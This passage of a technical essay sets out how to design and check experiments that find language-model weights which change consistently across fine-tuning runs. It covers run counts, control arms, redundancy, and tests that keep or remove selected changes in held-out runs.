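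| 50 | Jang and colleagues, CLIP on ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

These studies used a reasonable number of runs for what they measured, but none set out to test single weights, and their designs would not suit a weight-by-weight search. With two to five runs, such a search finds only weights that change very consistently, and even 50 runs would miss weights with an SNR of 0.5 under a Bonferroni correction.

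### A staged plan

1. **Pilot.** Train four runs with the final recipe, plus one exact repeat to measure hardware noise. Compute the cosine of every matrix, the pooled variances, $\delta_{\text{plan}}$ and $f$. If the cosine is close to zero, stop here and compare activations instead, or reconsider the recipe.
2. **Choice of unit.** Decide whether to test single weights, rows, heads or matrices, and which error rate to control. Write this down together with the number of runs and the rule for excluding failures. Train about 10% more runs than the table suggests, since some may fail. (Schurch and colleagues had to discard 10 of their 96 samples.)
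3. **Main runs.** Train all the planned runs before testing anything. Adding runs until a result becomes significant produces too many false positives. Leave out the pilot runs if they influenced the choice of unit, because the same noise would then count twice.
4. **Held-out runs.** Train at least two more, and use them only to measure how consistent the selected weights are in new runs.

Averaging the pilot's four updates also gives a direction in weight space that is a better unit to test than any single weight. Each new run can be reduced to one number, the dot product of its update with that direction. If the updates have a pairwise cosine of 0.2, signal makes up half of the pilot average's squared length. The dot product adds up the shared part over all the weights while most of the noise cancels, so with 10,000 effective weights its SNR could be 30 or more, even if no single weight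 has an SNR above 0.5. Six new runs would almost certainly pass a sign-flip test. Passing would show that the pilot's direction repeats, but not which weights are responsible.

The main runs can also be used to check for false positives without further training. Splitting the runs into pairs and subtracting one update from the other in each pair cancels any shared part, so every weight that the full procedure selects from these differences is a false positive. Colas and colleagues did a similar check by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups. With groups of five, a bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Schurch and colleagues did the same with samples of ordinary yeast, and one of the 11 programs they tested typically flagged about half of all genes.

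For the 7-billion-weight example, the concentrated case under Bonferroni would take 19 runs (5 pilot, 12 main and 2 held-out), which would cost about $25 at the list price. The even case would take 41 runs and about $54 with a 5% FDR, or 244 runs and about $320 under Bonferroni. For short supervised runs of this size, the researcher's time is likely to cost more than the computing.

### Savings that work and savings that mislead

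**Smaller models** are useful for testing the whole procedure, but their weights have no counterparts in the larger model, so a list of consistent weights doesn't transfer. They also save less time than the 6-operation rule suggests, because small models use processors inefficiently. In *Neurograf v1*, a model with 160 million weights was about 37 times smaller than one with 6 billion, but trained only about 15 times as fast.

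LoRA uses about a third less compute per token because the program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. NVIDIA lists 2,754 tokens per second per H100 for LoRA on a 70-billion-weight model and 1,862 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 1.5, though the two set-ups differed in other ways. For questions about single weights, that saving doesn't justify using LoRA unless all the runs share one random matrix $A$.

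Checkpoints of one run need no extra training, but they aren't replicates. Runs branched from a shared checkpoint halfway through training aren't independent replicates either. Branching would save nearly half of the compute, but the runs would share everything that happened in the first half, including its random variation. Kwok and colleagues found that small differences matter most early in training, so branching probably leaves out much of the noise.

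The value of **shorter runs** is harder to judge. In the idealised case where the GSNR predicts consistency across runs, a weight's squared SNR grows in proportion to the amount of data. Halving the tokens per run then doubles the number of runs needed, so the total compute stays the same. Having more runs gives a better estimate of the noise for the same compute. But shorter runs only show the effects of shorter training, so they miss changes that appear later.

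**Testing a random subset of the weights** does not reduce the compute per run, because every run still has to train the whole model. It also relaxes the Bonferroni threshold only slightly. Testing one weight in 10,000 would reduce the number of runs by about a third but leave 99.99% of the weights untested. Under FDR control, it does not reduce the number of runs, because the threshold depends on the share of weights with a signal, not their number. A random subset works well for the pilot, however, because a million weights per matrix are plenty for estimating variances, $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. For a 7-billion-weight model with 224 matrices, they take up less than 1 GB per run.

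**Pooling runs that differ in other settings** can work well when the claim is about one choice that many of them share. Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't have the compute to train 11 seeds of each recipe, but they had 15 separately trained models from several recipes, some with a second training phase and some without. The two groups differed by 6.9 points in accuracy (permutation p = 0.0008). This was the only effect on accuracy that held up after they discovered how much the seed mattered. The same approach could show which weights change consistently because of one part of a recipe, provided the other settings are balanced between the groups.

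## Checking whether consistent weights matter for behaviour

Consistency across runs doesn't show that a weight matters for the behaviour of interest. Some changes appear regardless of what the model is learning, and a behaviour can depend on changes to different weights in each run.

### Swapping half of the labels

Altaf's swapped-label control is good evidence of the first problem. Altaf trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. For the control, Altaf swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn.

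The real and control runs behaved differently, as intended. On about 190 new pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, and a second run with a new seed and new training pairs did so 74% of the time, while the control was at chance (51%). But their weight updates looked similar. The 16 strongest output directions of the two real runs overlapped by 0.28, and those of the first real run and the control by 0.27, while random spaces would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. Without the control, a researcher might have concluded that the directions shared by the two real runs encode the preferences.

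The experiment covers one model, with two real runs and one control, and the model learned the preferences only modestly. The design also favours a high overlap with the control, because the first real run and the control used the same pairs, while the second real run used new ones. The overlap does not account for signs either. At the start of DPO training, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so the control could have moved some weights the opposite way without lowering the overlap. A cross-run cosine would reveal such reversals, and a control trained on new pairs would remove the effect of the shared examples.

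### Where shared changes come from

**Weight decay**, with learning rate $\eta$ and decay setting $\lambda$, moves a weight $w$ towards zero by about $\eta\lambda T|w|$ over $T$ steps. Noise moves it by about $\eta\sqrt T$ under Adam, so decay alone gives an SNR of

$$\lambda\,|w|\,\sqrt{T}$$

After 1,000 steps with $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.06 for a weight of 0.02, which is far too small to detect, but 1.6 for a weight of 0.5. A list of consistent weights from such a recipe may therefore contain many of the largest pretrained weights. Altaf's runs used no weight decay, so decay can't explain their overlaps.

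The pretrained weights also influence which weights change. A weight's gradient is the activity of its input unit multiplied by the error signal at its output unit, summed over tokens. If a unit is strongly active on almost any text, its outgoing weights will tend to get large gradients whatever the data is about. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found stripes of changed weights in the same places in models trained on different data.

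**General adaptation to text** is a third source. Altaf also trained models on Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled, which leaves little to learn beyond how common each word is. On SmolLM2, the overlap between these updates and ordinary Wikipedia updates was 0.18, compared with 0.12 between Wikipedia and Python code. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the strongest direction of the update to the feed-forward output matrix often lined up with how frequent each token was in the training data, whether the model was trained on instruction data, code or shuffled text.

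### Subtracting a control arm

Subtracting the mean change in a set of control runs can remove these general changes. Suppose the part of a weight's change shared across the main runs is $g_j + c_j$, where $g_j$ is what any similar fine-tune would cause and $c_j$ comes from the content of interest. If the part shared across the control runs is $g_j$, the main runs' mean change minus the control runs' mean change estimates $c_j$.

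The table shows two weights whose changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, with six runs in each arm.

| | General part | Content part | Typical t against zero | Typical t for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight D | 2.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| Weight E | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.5 |

A test against zero would flag D, although most of its change is general, and would miss E, where the two parts cancel. A test of the difference would probably flag E but not D.

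Subtracting the control mean from every main run and testing the results against zero gives too many false positives, because any error in the control mean shifts every result by the same amount. With six runs in each arm, about 13% of weights with no true difference would pass a t-test at the 0.05 threshold. With six main runs and only one control run, about 38% would. Welch's t-test, the two-arm permutation test and differences between paired runs all avoid this problem.

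Even a real difference between the arms may not matter for the behaviour. The content of the data can also make answers longer or change their vocabulary, and $c_j$ includes the weight changes due to those effects.

### Different weights can do the same work

The second problem is that a weight can matter in one run without changing consistently across runs. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics and a sorting task. They trained only a random 1% of the weights and froze the rest, repeating this for 20 different subsets with the same training seed. The average Jaccard overlap between subsets was about 0.005, as expected by chance, yet nearly all of these runs matched or beat training every weight.

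Adewuyi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They estimate that the gradients of a model with 490 million weights lay mostly in about 44 directions, and a large random subset of weights can produce movement along all of them. The trained weights also have to move further to make up for the frozen ones. For a small step, the loss falls by the sum over weights of each weight's gradient times the distance it moves. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so training only 1% of the weights requires about 100 times the usual learning rate to lower the loss as much. Adewuyi and colleagues made this increase, using 0.0001 instead of 0.000001.

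When weights are redundant, a weight-by-weight test can miss changes that matter for behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the sum of 100 weights, and each run produces it by raising one randomly chosen weight by 1. The sum changes identically in every run, but each single weight has a mean change of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its SNR is 0.1. By the usual formula, detecting that change would take almost 800 runs. Yet in any run, undoing the change to the one weight that moved would remove the behaviour.

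A failed test for a single weight is therefore no evidence that its change was irrelevant to behaviour. Some LoRA runs, for example, learn the same function with different weights.

The random subsets show that different weights can serve the same purpose when training is restricted to them, but not that full fine-tuning uses different weights each time. The redundancy also has limits, since performance fell sharply when Adewuyi and colleagues trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer, and training collapsed more often with random subsets than with all the weights.

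Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found a case where the choice of weights mattered a great deal. They froze LoRA's matrix $A$ and trained only a small number of entries of $B$. In supervised fine-tuning on instructions, random entries came within one percentage point of entries selected by their gradients. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, however, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on school mathematics rose from 9.5% to only 9.8% when they trained 10,000 random entries, and to 64.2% when they trained 10,000 selected ones. Training the full adapter gave 62.8%.

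The selected entries were those with the largest average gradient over a set of examples before training, which favours entries whose gradients keep the same sign. Sehanobish and Lovering explain that supervised gradients point in similar directions from step to step, so almost any entry can accumulate a useful change. In reinforcement learning, successive gradients were nearly orthogonal, and most entries' changes largely cancelled. But selecting entries by their average squared gradient, which ignores the sign, worked about as well (63.2%), so it isn't clear that consistency made the selected entries useful.

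The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because 10,000 entries are only 0.0007% of the model's weights. Adewuyi and colleagues' random subsets also failed at about 15,000 weights. But Sehanobish and Lovering report that training more random entries did not help, so the number of weights may not be the whole explanation.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that change in full training. After a full run, they noted which weights had changed, reset the model to its starting weights, and trained again with the same data and settings, updating only the weights that had changed. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps.

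The retrained models matched the originals to within 0.00001 on 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and to within 0.0001 on all the weights. They also did at least as well on every test, averaging 41.9 compared with the original's 40.3 for DPO, and 72.2 compared with 69.8 for PRIME.

So training didn't need the other weights, at least when it repeated the same data. But some of the agreement is automatic, because a weight frozen during retraining will match if it barely moved in the original run. About 80% of the weights barely moved in the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues describe. If the share was similar in the retraining experiment, only about half of the retrained weights matched.

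The perfect match at the looser tolerance may also be partly automatic, because reinforcement learning moves weights so little that the starting model might come close to passing the same check. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a full reinforcement learning fine-tune of a model with 14.8 billion weights moved no weight by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. That is 0.0002 in a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02.

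The experiment also did not include random subsets of the same size. It shows that the changed weights are sufficient, but the random-subset results suggest that many other sets would be too. Neither experiment shows that a particular weight is necessary. Mukherjee and colleagues also took the list of weights from the run they were reproducing, so their result doesn't show that a list from one seed would work for another.

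### Keeping or removing changes in held-out runs

To find out whether consistent weights matter, a researcher can edit finished models and measure what they do. The test needs a few runs that played no part in selecting the weights, so that the same noise can't influence both the selection and the behaviour:

1. Select the consistent weights using the other runs, and save the list.
2. Take a held-out run and build two edited models. One keeps only that run's changes to the listed weights and resets every other weight to its starting value. The other resets only the listed weights.
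3. Measure the behaviour in the starting model, the fine-tuned model and both edited models, using the same test items.
4. Express each edited model's result as a share of the full gain:

$$\frac{\text{edited} - \text{starting}}{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{starting}}$$

5. Repeat this with comparison sets of weights, and in every held-out run.

A stricter version of the keep test replaces the held-out run's changes with the average changes from the selection runs. If the behaviour appears with the run's own changes but not with the averages, it probably depends on the part of the changes specific to that run.

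**Random sets.** The selected weights may have changed more than most, so random sets should match them in the size of the changes as well as in number. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar matching procedure for a related test that sets 1,000 weights to zero. Within each matrix, it sorts the weights into ten bins by absolute size and draws as many random weights from each bin as the targeted set has in that bin. For a keep-or-remove test, the bins should use the size of each weight's *change* in the held-out run, and they should be narrow at the top because the largest tenth of the changes can span a wide range.

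These comparison sets should contain real changes, not artificial noise. When Altaf added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B, the same size as the model's real post-training update, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Almost any set of real changes would look useful compared with random noise that harmful.

**The largest changes.** Another set should contain the weights with the largest average changes in the selection runs, and be the same size as the consistent set. If it does as well as the consistent set, estimating the SNR had no benefit over ranking weights by their average change. This set should have a fixed size rather than a fixed threshold, because in a case like that of *What Broke & Why*, a threshold of 1% of the standard deviation would select no weights.

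Removing part of an update also makes the update smaller, which can change behaviour by itself. When Altaf shrank every change in Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update to about three-quarters of its size, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.3% to 65.8%.

Testing random sets requires more measurements but no extra training. If the selected set has a larger effect than each of 19 random sets, the p-value is 0.05 for that run. Supporting a claim about the recipe requires several held-out runs, and at least six for a sign-flip test.

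The table gives the likely meaning of each combination, where "appears" and "disappears" mean clearly more than with matched random sets.

| Keep only the selected changes | Remove only the selected changes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears | These changes account for most of the behaviour |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains | These changes are enough, but so are the others |
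| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour disappears | These changes are necessary, but only work together with others |
| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour remains | No evidence that these changes matter for this behaviour |

The last result is weak evidence if the set is small. A thousand weights out of a billion may be too few for either edit to have a measurable effect, even if each weight contributes. Testing several set sizes, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the weights, shows whether editing the selected set has a larger effect than editing the random ones as the sets grow.

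Measuring a second, unrelated behaviour is also worthwhile. Some general weight changes make the model answer in the expected format, and removing them could lower every benchmark score without affecting the skill of interest.

### What published transplants have found

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues ran an early version of the keep test in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks and copied a few of the fine-tuned values into the pretrained model. Copying at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance on every task. Random sets of that size did much worse, as did the weights that had changed most.

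Panigrahi and colleagues found each set by searching for the weights whose fine-tuned values gave the lowest loss on the task. With about 85 million changes to choose from, such a search could assemble a working solution that full fine-tuning did not rely on. The result also depended on the optimiser, as models trained with AdamW contained no such small set unless the researchers penalised changes to the weights during training. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) later limited the size of the set directly, with similar results on language tasks and better ones when merging vision models.

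Sehanobish and Lovering tested finished LoRA adapters by setting entries of $B$ to zero, starting with those that had the largest average squared gradients before training. In all four settings, accuracy fell faster than when they removed random entries. An adapter that had raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points lost up to 12.2 points. But in reinforcement learning, the entries with the largest squared gradients had moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones, so removing them also removed more of the update. A comparison with random entries that had changed by similar amounts would show how much of the difference remains.

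*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) made both kinds of edit and included matched comparisons. It examined two general models and the medical models that other teams had trained from them, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, the medical models scored 8.5 and 4.5 percentage points higher than the general ones. The table gives the share of that gain in each edited model, averaged over ten draws for the random sets.

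| Changes applied to the general model | MedGemma | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and feed-forward changes | 97% | 118% |
| The same, at half their size | 86% | 87% |
| Feed-forward only | 70% | 102% |
| Random set with as many weights as feed-forward | 81% | 112% |
| Random set with the same squared size as feed-forward | 56% | 110% |
| All except feed-forward | 36% | 29% |
| All except attention | 70% | 76% |

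The feed-forward changes recovered most of the gain, and removing them reduced performance the most, but random sets with as many weights recovered even more. Without the random sets for comparison, the first two results would suggest that the feed-forward changes hold the medical knowledge. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* concludes that neither the feed-forward nor the attention changes uniquely explain the gain. The feed-forward matrices also hold most of the update (88% of its squared size in HuatuoGPT-o1), which could be why removing their changes does more damage than removing the attention changes.

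Halving every weight change still left about 86% of the gain in both models. A behaviour that survives this will often survive the removal of many individual changes too, so if an edited model keeps 70% or 80% of the gain, that is not strong evidence that the changes it retains matter. The test would be more sensitive with a measure that levels off later as the changes grow, such as the probability of the correct answer.

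Small differences in the table mean little, because 10% of the gain for HuatuoGPT-o1 is about eight questions. "Feed-forward only" and "all except attention" should be the same model, because the update changes only attention and feed-forward weights. Their figures agree for MedGemma but not for HuatuoGPT-o1, so something else must have differed between the two HuatuoGPT-o1 measurements.

None of these studies selected weights using some seeds and then edited those weights in others. Sehanobish and Lovering came closest, because their scores used gradients from before training rather than the finished update. They found that a new random $A$ changed which entries scored highest, although the top entries were still in the same kinds of matrices and layers. For LoRA at least, a keep-or-remove test on held-out runs may therefore work better for whole matrices than for single weights.
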